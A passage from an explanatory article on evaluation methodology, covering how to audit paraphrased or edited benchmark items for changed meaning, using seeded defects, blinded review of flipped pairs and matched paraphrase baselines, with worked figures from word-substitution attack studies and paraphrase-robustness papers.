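| Always answers "same" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.0% |
| Lenient | 10 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 98.0% |
| Strict | 19 of 20 | 40 of 980 | 95.9% |

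The strict judge leaves only one faulty rewrite in the evaluation, but it has the lowest agreement because it rejects more sound rewrites. An evaluator who chose by agreement alone would prefer a judge that catches half the faults, or even one that catches none. The share of faults caught is more informative, especially if the evaluator reports it separately for changed numbers, lost facts and altered certainty. A random sample of 200 of these rewrites would contain only about four faulty ones, too few to estimate that share, so the evaluator would need to add rewrites made faulty on purpose, called seeded defects.

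## How can an auditor actively search for faulty rewrites?

A random spot check estimates how many rewrites are faulty, but not how much the faults affect the result. Faulty rewrites usually change the tested model's answer more often than sound ones, so they make up a larger share of the pairs where the answer changes than of all pairs. In an adversarial audit, the auditor looks for faults where they are most likely to be and tests whether the audit's own checkers would notice them.

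### Faults among the flips

Suppose that the content has drifted in 30 of 1,000 rewrites. The tested model changes its answer on 60% of those, and on 4% of the 970 sound pairs:

| | Pairs | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty rewrites | 30 | 18 |
| Sound rewrites | 970 | 39 |
| All | 1,000 | 57 |
| **Faulty share** | **3%** | **32%** |

A reviewer who reads 57 random pairs will find one or two faulty rewrites, but one who reads the 57 flipped pairs could find 18. In general, if a share d of the pairs is faulty, and the model flips on a share a of the faulty pairs and a share b of the sound ones, then

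faulty share of flips = d × a ÷ (d × a + (1 − d) × b)

If this model also flipped on 40% of the sound pairs, the share would be only about 4%.

Flipped pairs need a separate audit, but reviewers shouldn't know which pairs flipped. A reviewer who knows that the answer changed may look for a fault in the rewrite to excuse the model. Suppose reviewers see only flipped pairs, find all 18 faults and wrongly reject 10% of the sound pairs they see. If the auditor deletes every rejected pair, the flip rate falls to 3.6%, below the 4% rate for sound pairs.

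The auditor should mix unflipped pairs with the flipped ones and hide the tested model's answers from reviewers. For example, reviewers could read all 57 flipped pairs and 100 of the 943 unflipped ones. If they find 18 faults among the flipped pairs and one among the unflipped, that one fault scales up to 9.43 across all 943 unflipped pairs. The estimated total is then about 27 faults in 1,000 pairs, or 2.7%. Dividing the 19 faults found by the 157 pairs read would give 12%, which is too high because flipped pairs are overrepresented in the sample.

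Pairs where the model's answer doesn't flip can also contain most of the faults. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested a fine-tuned MedGemma 4B on 861 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, with about five paraphrases of each from PSF-Med. Some rewrites asked whether a doctor could rule out a finding instead of whether it was present, which reverses the correct answer. By PSF-Med's own labels, about 20% of the rewrites either changed the question in this way or inverted it with a negation. Removing them only reduced the number of questions with a flipped answer from 114 to 104.

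The fine-tuning may explain this, because it rewarded the model for answering paraphrases consistently. A model that answers "yes" to both "Is fluid present?" and "Can you rule out fluid?" contradicts itself, but counting flips would classify it as stable. The labels came from fixed rules, and a person had individually reviewed a rewrite for only 28 of the 861 questions, so other faults may remain among the 104.

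Comparing flipped and unflipped pairs on simple measures such as length is less informative. In *Hallucination-R1*, the paraphrases that made a model fail were about as long and as grammatically complex as those that didn't, so length and complexity probably didn't cause the failures. But the comparison can't rule out a change in meaning, because changing "the pain might be spreading" to "the pain is spreading" hardly affects either measure.

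### Rewrites that most models fail

An auditor can narrow the search by giving the same rewrites to several models. A rewrite may be faulty if most models answer it wrongly after answering the original correctly, whereas a failure by only one model may mean that the model is fragile. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) applies this idea to mathematics, flagging a paraphrase if at least six of nine models, or three of four, fail it after passing the original.

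In MathCheck, a published test of mathematical reasoning, this method found four faulty paraphrases in 129 groups of questions for less than $10. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. GPT-4o had probably given the expected answer to some of the faulty paraphrases and so gained credit for missing a change that other models noticed. The scores must have been close, because removing four of 129 groups can change a score by only about three percentage points.

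In their own data, Thomas and Thomas audited 15 paraphrases that reworded a logical connective and found that seven (47%) were wrong. Such an error could turn "If a number is divisible by 4, it is even" into "A number is divisible by 4 exactly when it is even". The second statement is false for 6, so a good model should reject it.

The method misses faults that don't change the correct answer. If the paraphrase said "divisible by 8" instead of "divisible by 4", the statement would still be true and the models would still accept it. The method also flags sound paraphrases that are hard for every model, so a person has to read each flagged pair before removing it. Otherwise the auditor would delete evidence of a weakness that the models share.

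### Planting faults to measure the miss rate

A checker that finds few faults may be looking at good rewrites or may be missing bad ones. Seeded defects can distinguish the two:

1. Choose some rewrites that careful reviewers have confirmed as sound.
2. Introduce one fault into each, such as a lost symptom or a changed number, and record its type.
3. Mix these rewrites with the others without telling the checker.
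4. Count how many of the planted faults the checker catches.
5. Remove the seeded pairs before calculating any flip rate.

Here is an invented result for 40 planted faults:

| Type of fault | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 10 | 10 |
| Changed question | 10 | 9 |
| Lost symptom | 10 | 5 |
| Altered certainty | 10 | 4 |
| **All** | **40** | **28** |

The checker catches 70% of the planted faults. If it also finds 21 real faults in the full set, the estimated total is 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30. With only 40 planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 55% to 82%, which would put the total between 26 and 38.

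The estimate also assumes that the real faults resemble the planted ones. If all the real faults altered certainty, the estimated total based on the same 21 would be more than 50. Planted faults should therefore be as subtle as real ones and include the types that the rewriting model tends to produce. They should also be fairly rare, because people who see a fault in every second pair may read more carefully than usual.

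The seeds need checking too. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tests LLM judges, which grade other models' work. For three benchmarks, GPT-4o mini rewrote answers in ways that should change the grade, such as breaking the grading rules, or in ways that should not, such as changing the wording or layout. Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether each rewrite deserved its intended grade, and a person could accept, edit or reject it. When Gemini returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked its own rewrite instead.

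The human reviewers made no edits for these three benchmarks. The fourth used records of AI agents responding to harmful requests, and GPT-4o edited 16 records to break the grading rules and 16 to satisfy them. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the records meant to break the rules, but only two of those meant to satisfy them. Dev and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to GPT-4o's safety guardrails. Without the corrections, some records meant to break the rules might not have broken them, and a judge that correctly passed those records would have seemed to miss a violation. On the corrected records, Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations, and the other three judges missed two each.

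The software also submits exact copies, which show how inconsistent a judge is even when nothing has been rewritten. On a set of student essays, the judges gave the expected score to 60% of the paraphrases on average but to only 37.5% of the exact copies. Each test used about ten essays, so the gap may be due to chance, but it would be wrong to blame the paraphrasing for most of the mismatches.

### How *Brittlebench* checked its edits

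*Brittlebench* combines several kinds of edit, so its validation needed more than one procedure. Romanou and colleagues changed questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways:

- They damaged the text with typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and merged or split words. By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo.
- They padded the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines.
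- They added a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- They had GPT-4o paraphrase the question by changing the vocabulary, the sentence structure or anything it liked.

The most harmful kind of text damage lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 9.3 and 5.7 points, respectively. A single edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

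The human checks covered the four kinds of text damage most likely to destroy information, and the paraphrases. These were separate tasks with separate agreement figures:

| | Typos, missing words, merged and split words | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| What the raters decided | Whether the edit removed or changed crucial information | Quality from 1 to 5 |
| Exact agreement between people | 89.2% | 90.2% |
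| Weighted kappa between people | 0.714 | 0.781 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| LLM judge | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| Exact agreement between judge and people | 94.0% | 83.3% |
| Weighted kappa between judge and people | Not reported | 0.678 |

Weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement between 1 and 5 more than one between 4 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha is another measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

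For the damaged text, three experts labelled 35 pairs for each of the 24 combinations of benchmark and edit, or 840 pairs. The GPT-5 judge checked 100 pairs per combination and flagged five of the 2,400. In those five, the edit had affected something essential, for example by splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" from a description of a quantity. All five came from two benchmarks and two kinds of edit. These combinations included at most 400 checked pairs, so the judge flagged at least 1.25% of them, compared with 0.2% overall.

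The human raters reported damage far more often than the judge did. The 94% agreement between them offers little reassurance, since it is high only because both passed most of the pairs.

The deliberately poor paraphrases in the rated sample could also have served as seeded defects, but the paper doesn't report how many of them the raters or the judge marked down. Their wording was unlike the originals', so they were probably easier to catch than a paraphrase that omits one symptom. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the paraphrases, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's (rank correlation 0.447).

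Paraphrasing did little harm to most models, which Romanou and colleagues suggest may be because the models are robust to it or because GPT-4o made the questions easier by standardising the language. An edit that makes an item easier is also an off-target change, and it could hide real sensitivity to wording. An auditor who looks only for lost information would miss this kind of edit.

### Listing every difference

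A reviewer who knows that a rewrite was meant to change a patient's gender may find that change and stop looking. Take this faulty gender swap of the original triage message:

> A 58-year-old woman has had a mild ache in her upper abdomen since this morning. She feels sick and has been sweating. She takes tablets for high blood pressure. Should she go to an emergency department today?

The auditor can delay naming the target attribute:

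1. Show a person or a model both messages in random order, without saying which is the original or what the edit was for.
2. Ask for every difference, with the matching words from each message.
3. Name the target attribute and cross out the differences it explains.
4. Ask whether any remaining difference could affect the correct answer.

Here, step 3 removes "man", "woman" and the pronouns from the list. The change from "dull" to "mild" and the loss of "heavily" remain, and both make the woman's case sound less serious. This method can find changes that the auditor didn't think to put on a checklist. It works less well for heavy paraphrases, where almost every phrase differs and the list becomes too long to be useful. Seeded defects can show how many differences a particular reader or model leaves out.

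If the instruction allows only certain words to change, a program can compare the rewrite with the original and flag any other change. For a gender swap, it would accept "he" for "she" and flag every other altered word. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025), a model was told to replace only the masked words in a text, but in rare cases it replaced others, even at temperature 0. A word-by-word comparison would catch these errors. Rewrites into a dialect change too many words for this method, so auditors may translate them back before comparing them with the original.

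### Training a classifier to find traces of rewriting

Some off-target changes are too small to notice in a single pair but consistent across thousands. A rewriting model might make women's messages slightly longer or more polite, for example. To test for this, an auditor can train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups:

1. Replace every word that expresses the target attribute with the same placeholder in both versions, so that "he" and "she" both become "[person]".
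2. Divide the pairs into a training set and a test set, keeping both versions of each pair together.
3. Train the classifier to tell originals from rewrites, one text at a time.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.

If the test set has 200 originals and 200 rewrites, a classifier that is only guessing will usually score between 45% and 55%. An accuracy of 75% would mean something besides the masked words distinguishes the versions, and the auditor can check which words or features the classifier relies on. The difference may be harmless, since a model's prose is often recognisable. An evaluator can give both versions the rewriting model's style by rewriting twice.

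A classifier can score near 50% even when some rewrites are faulty. If 3% of the rewrites each lose a different symptom, the classifier has no consistent pattern to learn. The test is therefore useful for finding systematic changes of style but not isolated faults.

*Beyond Agreement* (2024) uses a simpler relative of this test on student essays that language models had corrected, simplified or made more complex. It compares originals and rewrites on seven measures of length, vocabulary, sentence structure and errors. For each measure, it calculates

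d = (mean of rewrites − mean of originals) ÷ pooled standard deviation

For example, if originals average 38 words, rewrites average 44 and the standard deviation is 12, then d is 0.5. A large d is a warning sign unless the edit was supposed to change that measure, in which case it is desirable. Unlike a classifier, this method can find only the differences that someone chose to measure.

### Rewrites that change nothing

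A rewrite can also fail by leaving the text unchanged. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, call this a silent no-op and describe one in their own tests of two 7-billion-parameter models on five safety benchmarks. One edit was meant to change the style of the labels on multiple-choice answers. The software stored the new style where an older part of the program looked for it, but the part that built the final prompts did not look there, so the labels stayed the same.

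When the researchers checked the older part, only 0.2% of the edited TruthfulQA prompts and 1.8% of the edited BBQ prompts were identical to the originals. Of the prompts the scorer used, 100% were identical on both benchmarks. The models had never seen the edit, so they would have seemed perfectly robust to it.

Rules for restructuring sentences failed less completely. They left 57% to 93% of the texts unchanged because the questions didn't contain the phrases the rules searched for. If 75% of rewrites are identical to the originals and a model flips on 20% of the rest, the reported flip rate is only 5%. Chataigner and colleagues deliberately keep the original when no paraphrase passes their filters, which has a similar effect.

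An auditor can catch rewrites that changed nothing by comparing the final prompts character by character, after all formatting. Li and colleagues require fewer than 20% of the prompts to be identical, a limit they chose for practical reasons. Their evidence comes from one audit with 200 items per benchmark, so it shows that such errors can go unnoticed but not how common they are.

### Comparing outputs and running code

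An auditor can find other false flips by reading the tested model's full answers. Li and colleagues first used a program that searched each answer for the chosen option. For one model on TruthfulQA, it recognised only 44% of the answers and counted the rest as wrong. An edit that changed how the model phrased its answer could therefore change the score even if the model chose the same option.

Romanou and colleagues found a different problem on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. When they split words in the prompt, models copied the stray spaces into their code, which then failed to run. The intended logic in the code was often intact, so an auditor who looked only at the score could wrongly conclude that the models could no longer solve the tasks.

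An auditor can test rewritten code by running it and the original on the same inputs and comparing the results. A mismatch exposes a fault, but matching results don't prove that the two programs always behave alike. Researchers often skip such checks when they reuse published rules that are supposed to rewrite code without changing what it does, such as renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another.

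Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 of these rules in 28 publications. They took 39 from four publications that shared their software and applied them to C and C++ functions from open-source projects. They read up to 20 rewritten functions per rule and rejected the rule if any behaved differently from the original. They rejected 23 of the 39. One rejected rule moved the definition of a counter into the first of two loops, which left the second loop with an undefined variable.

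A single fault was enough to reject a rule, so 59% is not the share of rewritten functions that were faulty. The rules may have worked on the data they were designed for. One renaming rule, for instance, didn't handle assembly code, which some of the new functions contained. But a rule that one study has validated can still fail on another study's data.

The 16 remaining rules may have faults too, because finding no faults in 20 functions is compatible with a fault rate of up to 14%. When Hort and colleagues applied these rules, two models that detect security flaws changed their predictions in 49% of cases. Even if 14% of the rewritten functions were faulty and every fault changed a prediction, the faults would explain less than a third of the changes.

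## How much reported fragility came from changed content?

Researchers met this problem several years before language models did the rewriting, when simpler programs altered texts one word at a time. Adversarial examples, inputs changed on purpose to make a model fail, began in image recognition, where a change too slight for people to notice could make a model mislabel a picture. Readers can see any change to a text, so researchers looked instead for changes that kept the meaning.

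A word-substitution attack starts from a text that a model labels correctly and replaces words with supposed synonyms until the label changes. Its success rate is the share of texts whose label it manages to change. TextFooler, an attack from 2019, succeeded on 85% to 95% of texts against BERT, a widely used language model of the time. This would mean BERT was extremely fragile if all those substitutions kept the meaning.

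### Published attacks under stricter rules

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested that condition for TextFooler and an earlier attack, GeneticAttack. Ten online workers compared each original with its altered version and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers proposed that an attack should count as preserving meaning only if its average rating was at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

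Some of the faults were obvious. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and in another, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for half of TextFooler's texts and about a third of GeneticAttack's. Earlier studies had often asked people how "similar" the original and altered texts were, but Morris and colleagues warn that people call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

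The researchers then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its rules. They required swapped words and whole sentences to be much more similar to the originals, chose the similarity thresholds from human ratings, and rejected any substitution that added a grammatical error.

| Texts | Meaning rating, old rules | Meaning rating, strict rules | Success, old rules | Success, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
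| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Strict thresholds reject some sound substitutions too, so the fall in success of 71 to 88 percentage points doesn't measure how many texts changed meaning. Most of the fall came from one rule, the minimum similarity between the swapped words. Without it, success on the Rotten Tomatoes sentences rose from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas dropping the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. The success rate with only sound substitutions probably lies between the old figure and the strict one.

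Some fragility clearly did not come from changed content. One reviewer advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack CD instead. Changing "film" to "films" flipped BERT's label for the review from negative to positive.

The loose rules had also misled researchers about which attack was better. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but its rules allowed replacement words that were less similar to the originals. When Morris and colleagues tested both search methods under the same rules, GeneticAttack's method succeeded slightly more often. The rates were 95.0% for GeneticAttack's method and 91.1% for TextFooler's under TextFooler's old rules, and 12.0% and 10.6% under the strict ones.

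### How readers labelled the altered texts

Readers can also label the altered text, which tests whether the correct answer survived. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge short reviews, some of them altered by one of nine attacks. The participants disagreed with the original sentiment label on 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. If readers err equally often on both kinds of text, and each alteration either keeps or reverses the sentiment, then the attacks reversed the sentiment of about 22% of the altered texts.

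Readers chose the original label for only 55.4% of the texts from BAE and CLARE, hardly better than guessing between two labels. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. For TextFooler and three other attacks, readers chose the original label for between 84.2% and 87.5% of the texts, not significantly below the 88.78% for unaltered texts.

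This looks much better for TextFooler than the earlier ratings did, but keeping the correct label is a weaker standard than keeping the meaning, because a review can lose many details and still be favourable. When Dyrmishi and colleagues showed people both versions and asked whether the meaning was preserved, TextFooler averaged 2.47 on a scale where 2 meant "somehow" and 3 meant "almost".

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could write better adversarial examples than programs. They had 43 online workers replace words in film reviews while watching how each change affected a classifier. The workers got it to misclassify 86% of reviews when they could make any substitution, but only 48.8% when they had to keep the meaning and grammar.

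The people rewriting the texts were supposed to keep the original sentiment, but they often changed it. Other people judged that only 58% of the successful rewrites, those that flipped the model's answer, kept the sentiment, compared with 90% of the unsuccessful ones. An auditor should likewise expect more faults among generated paraphrases that flip an answer. Counting only the successes that kept the sentiment lowers the success rate from 48.8% to about 28%. The lower figure is approximate because the researchers left out texts whose average rating fell exactly in the middle of the scale.

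By the same test, 93% of TextFooler's successful rewrites kept the sentiment. In one of them, "one of the dullest movies" became "one of the neatest movies", and readers still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment rating. The edit reversed the sentence's meaning, but the rest of the review presumably made the writer's opinion clear. A classifier that labeled the review positive was wrong, although the edit had changed evidence relevant to the label.

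### What "around 90%" invalid means

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) screened examples from automatic attacks on five language tasks to build a cleaner benchmark. They report in their abstract that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. The details in the paper support a lower figure, because people never saw most of the rejected examples.

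An automatic filter first removed 60% to 80% of the examples. It discarded those that caused errors in only one of three models, and word substitutions that altered more than 15% of the words. Neither criterion tests meaning, since an edit that causes an error in only one model can still be a good paraphrase. Five people then labelled each remaining example. About 30% to 40% failed because fewer than four of the five agreed, and another 20% to 30% because the agreed label differed from the original. People therefore rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the examples they saw, but only the 20% to 30% with a different agreed label had clearly acquired a new correct answer.

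Even these shares probably overstate how often the attacks changed a text's meaning. Annotators saw only examples that had already caused errors in three models, and an edit that changes the meaning is more likely to do that than one that preserves it. The original texts can also be ambiguous, which would lower annotator agreement even when the edit preserved the meaning.

The models still made many errors on the cleaned benchmark. DeBERTa, the best performer, averaged about 93 on the original tasks and 65 on the TextFooler examples that had passed every check. This drop is good evidence of real fragility, since annotators agreed on the answers. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary synonym would mislead DeBERTa, because Wang and colleagues kept only edits that had already fooled similar models.

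### Thirteen models and filtered paraphrases

The generated paraphrases in newer evaluations read far better than "sappy motorbike", so their faults are harder to see. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models and tried to exclude content drift. The questions came from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH-500 (harder maths problems).

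GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, following a hint such as reordering the clauses or adopting a polite tone. Each paraphrase then had to pass three checks:

1. It shared less than 80% of its words with the original, which removed near-copies.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as an LLM judge, answered yes when asked whether the two questions had the same intent and meaning.
3. A separate entailment model gave a probability of at least 0.75 in both directions.

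The same model wrote the paraphrases, judged them and took the test. The entailment model provided an independent check, though such models are less reliable on questions than on statements.

The tested models' average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points after paraphrasing, but a much larger share of individual answers changed. The paper's main measure, the mismatch rate, is the share of questions on which the answer to the original differs from the most common answer across the paraphrases. For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, the mismatch rate was 23.1%. Its majority-vote accuracy across the paraphrases was still 16.9%, the same as its accuracy on the originals, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

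A mismatch can occur without the model losing or gaining a correct answer, because the two factual benchmarks count declining to answer as a third category. The same Qwen model had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA, where it answered 1.1% of the original questions correctly and 0.6% by majority vote, so at most 1.7 of the 21.8 points can involve a correct answer. In the other cases, it switched between a wrong answer and no answer. That is still inconsistent, but readers may take "instability" to mean something worse.

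### What happened when GPT-5 also had to approve

Human raters had agreed with the filter least often on GSM8K, at 92.4%. To find out whether the remaining faults mattered, Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a second judge, keeping a paraphrase only if both judges approved it. These are some of the mismatch rates:

| Tested model | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
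|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 2.18% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 2.67% | 1.98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.12% | 2.69% | 2.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 11.56% | 12.77% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 13.68% | 12.62% | 13.10% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.70% | 19.15% | 18.78% |
| *Paraphrases per question* | *8.44* | *4.37* | *7.30* |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that average accuracy still changes little while many individual answers change. This is convincing for the weaker models, since adding GPT-5 lowered LLaMA-3 8B's rate by only about 4% of its value, and Qwen3 0.6B's rate rose.

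The stronger models lost a larger share of their reported mismatch, about a third for GPT-4.1 and about half for GPT-4.1-mini. In percentage points, their drops of 1.1 and 1.3 were only slightly larger than LLaMA-3 8B's 0.6. The same amount of drift makes up a larger share of a low mismatch rate, so evaluating stronger models requires cleaner paraphrases.

Drift may not explain the whole fall. The number of paraphrases per question also dropped, from 8.44 to 7.30, so fewer answers were counted to find the most common one. A smaller vote is usually less stable, which would tend to raise the mismatch rate. But GPT-5 may have rejected heavily reworded paraphrases more often, including sound ones, which would lower it. The counts are also small, with GPT-4.1's rate corresponding to about 30 questions before the change and 19 after it.

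The middle column shows that a judge that rejects more paraphrases doesn't necessarily find more faulty ones. GPT-5.4-mini removed nearly half of the paraphrases and GPT-5 about 14%, yet GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell further after GPT-5's filtering. Testing both judges on paraphrases with deliberately planted errors would have shown which was better at catching changes in meaning.

### One faulty paraphrase in a set of eight

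Faults accumulate when an evaluation uses many paraphrases of each question. If people's disagreement with the filter means that 7.6% of the accepted GSM8K paraphrases were faulty, and faults occur independently, then the share of sets with at least one fault is

1 − (1 − 0.076)^8.44 ≈ 0.49

About half of the sets would contain a faulty paraphrase, even though more than nine in ten paraphrases are sound.

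Both assumptions are doubtful. The paper doesn't state whether the annotators also saw paraphrases that the filter had rejected. If they did, some disagreements concerned sound paraphrases the filter had wrongly rejected, and the fault rate among accepted paraphrases could be lower or higher than 7.6%. Faults may also cluster within sets. For instance, an ambiguous original could lead GPT-4.1-mini to make the same mistake in every version. If every faulty paraphrase belonged to a set whose paraphrases were all faulty, only 7.6% of the sets would be affected.

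GPT-4.1's answers provide a rough check on how many paraphrases changed the solution. It solved 94% of the original GSM8K problems, so if half of the sets contained a paraphrase with a different solution, it should have given a mix of right and wrong answers in nearly half of all sets. The paper's tables give different figures for how often this happened, ranging from 9% to 27%. Either fewer than half of the sets contained a faulty paraphrase, or many faulty paraphrases had the same solution as the original. The second explanation is plausible because small changes to a maths problem can leave the calculation the same.

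How much these faults matter depends on the measure. A single faulty paraphrase rarely changes the mismatch rate, because the majority answer across the versions usually stays the same. If each of eight paraphrases independently had a 7.6% chance of being faulty, five or more would be faulty in only about one set in 9,000. Independent faults therefore can't explain GPT-4.1's mismatch rate of 3.09%, although faults that cluster in the same sets could.

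The paper also reports "reliable capability", the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every version. One faulty paraphrase can therefore make a model fail the whole set. Faghih and colleagues say the gap between this measure and a model's best-case accuracy remains substantial under the stricter filters, but they show it only in charts. Stricter filtering raised human agreement on GSM8K to about 97.7%. By the same calculation, about 16% of sets averaging 7.30 paraphrases would still contain a fault.

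Faulty paraphrases also lower average accuracy. On GSM8K, all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, and the losses had little to do with how unstable the models were. GPT-4.1-mini, with the lowest mismatch rate, lost 5.3 points, while Qwen3 0.6B, with the highest, lost 4.4. Faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern because they lower the scores of strong and weak models alike. If 7.6% of paraphrases had a different correct answer, a model with 94% accuracy would lose up to 7 points, so changed content could account for its entire loss. Majority voting removes most of the effect. GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell by 4.3 points, but its majority-vote accuracy fell by only 0.4.

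### Thirty-four models and unchecked paraphrases

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study with much weaker validation. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and 34 models answered them. No person or entailment model checked the paraphrases.

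The paraphrasing instructions created some risk of changing the questions' content. They required GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which makes a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" awkward to paraphrase, and to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, each question gives the beginning of a passage and four possible endings to choose from. A rewriting model that completes the beginning may add its own ending, and then none of the four fits.

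Lunardi and colleagues inferred that the paraphrases were sound from how the tested models answered them. The number of different answers per question rose steadily as they added paraphrases, in both the original and the reverse order. They argue that faulty paraphrases would have produced an erratic pattern. But adding a paraphrase can never lower this count, so it would rise or stay level however bad the paraphrases were.

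The paper's other evidence is that accuracy averaged 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. This suggests that later paraphrases were no worse than earlier ones, but both could be faulty equally often. The paper's conclusion acknowledges that the paraphrases need further validation, including manual checks.

Most models scored lower after paraphrasing. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did worse, five stayed within the normal range for paraphrased versions and one improved. Across all the benchmarks, average accuracy was about 0.59 on the original questions, which suggests a fall of roughly 5 percentage points, though the original and paraphrased averages cover slightly different sets of questions.

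For drift alone to cause a fall of that size, at least 8.5% of the paraphrases would have to be faulty (0.05 ÷ 0.59), and more if models sometimes chose the expected option anyway. That rate is plausible, since people disagreed with Faghih and colleagues' filter on 7.6% of maths pairs. But the best option in a multiple-choice question often stays the same after a small change of meaning, and nobody has measured the fault rate in this set. Lunardi and colleagues also suggest that models had memorised some of the older benchmarks, so new wording removed an unfair advantage. Their evidence is a weak correlation across six benchmarks, which was not statistically significant.

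The model rankings are more trustworthy than the drop in scores. Lunardi and colleagues compared the rankings before and after paraphrasing using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so, ties aside, more than 95% of model pairs stayed in the same order. Faulty items that cause every model to err lower all the scores without changing the order much, so the ranking can stay nearly the same even when changes in meaning make the scores unreliable.

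The models' order was also easy to preserve because their average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%. When models have nearly equal scores, a few faults can change their order, as happened in MathCheck.

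## Do reported demographic biases exceed the effect of ordinary rewording?

A bias test can mislead even when every rewrite is sound, because swapping a patient's gender also changes the wording. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 clinical evaluation that shares its title with the CheckList paper, reports that adding a demographic prefix to medical questions changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers. That figure alone doesn't show how many answers another small edit would have changed.

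Yang and colleagues measure how often ordinary paraphrasing changes a model's answers and use this as a baseline for targeted edits such as gender swaps. They argue that if a gender swap changes no more answers than a paraphrase does, the result doesn't show that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

### The MedQA comparison

Yang and colleagues selected 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA in which gender should not affect the answer. They swapped every gendered word and, separately, had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence in each question. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1 answered the results:

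| Model size | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

For the smaller model, the gap is about seven questions out of 919, which could easily be due to chance. The p-value implies a margin of error of about ±2.6 percentage points, so gender could still account for up to about three points of the flip rate.

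The paper's abstract gives only the smaller model's figures. For the larger model, the gender swap flipped the answers to 7.4% of questions, while paraphrasing alone flipped 6.0%. The difference, about 13 questions, is statistically significant, but attributing the whole 7.4% to gender would greatly overstate its effect.

### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

A fair comparison needs a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the targeted edit, because heavier paraphrases can flip more answers. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B increasingly heavy paraphrases of 100 patient vignettes. As the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a visit.

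To make the paraphrase change as much of the text as the targeted edit does, they count the tokens that the targeted edit adds, removes or replaces, and divide by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 then paraphrases the original until the share of tokens changed is within half a percentage point of the targeted edit's share. If it fails 50 times, they keep the closest attempt that doesn't exceed that share. One message came from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes ached after she sneezed. Swapping her gender changed one token out of 58, so the matched paraphrase also changed one, describing the ache as "fairly intense" instead of "somewhat intense".

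A simpler baseline adds the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the start of every message. This keeps all the original facts but adds a new one, and a doctor might suspect that a patient who needs company is more seriously ill. The added sentence also has a fixed length, so it doesn't match the size of the targeted edit, which may change one word or a hundred.

### Changes that don't flip the answer

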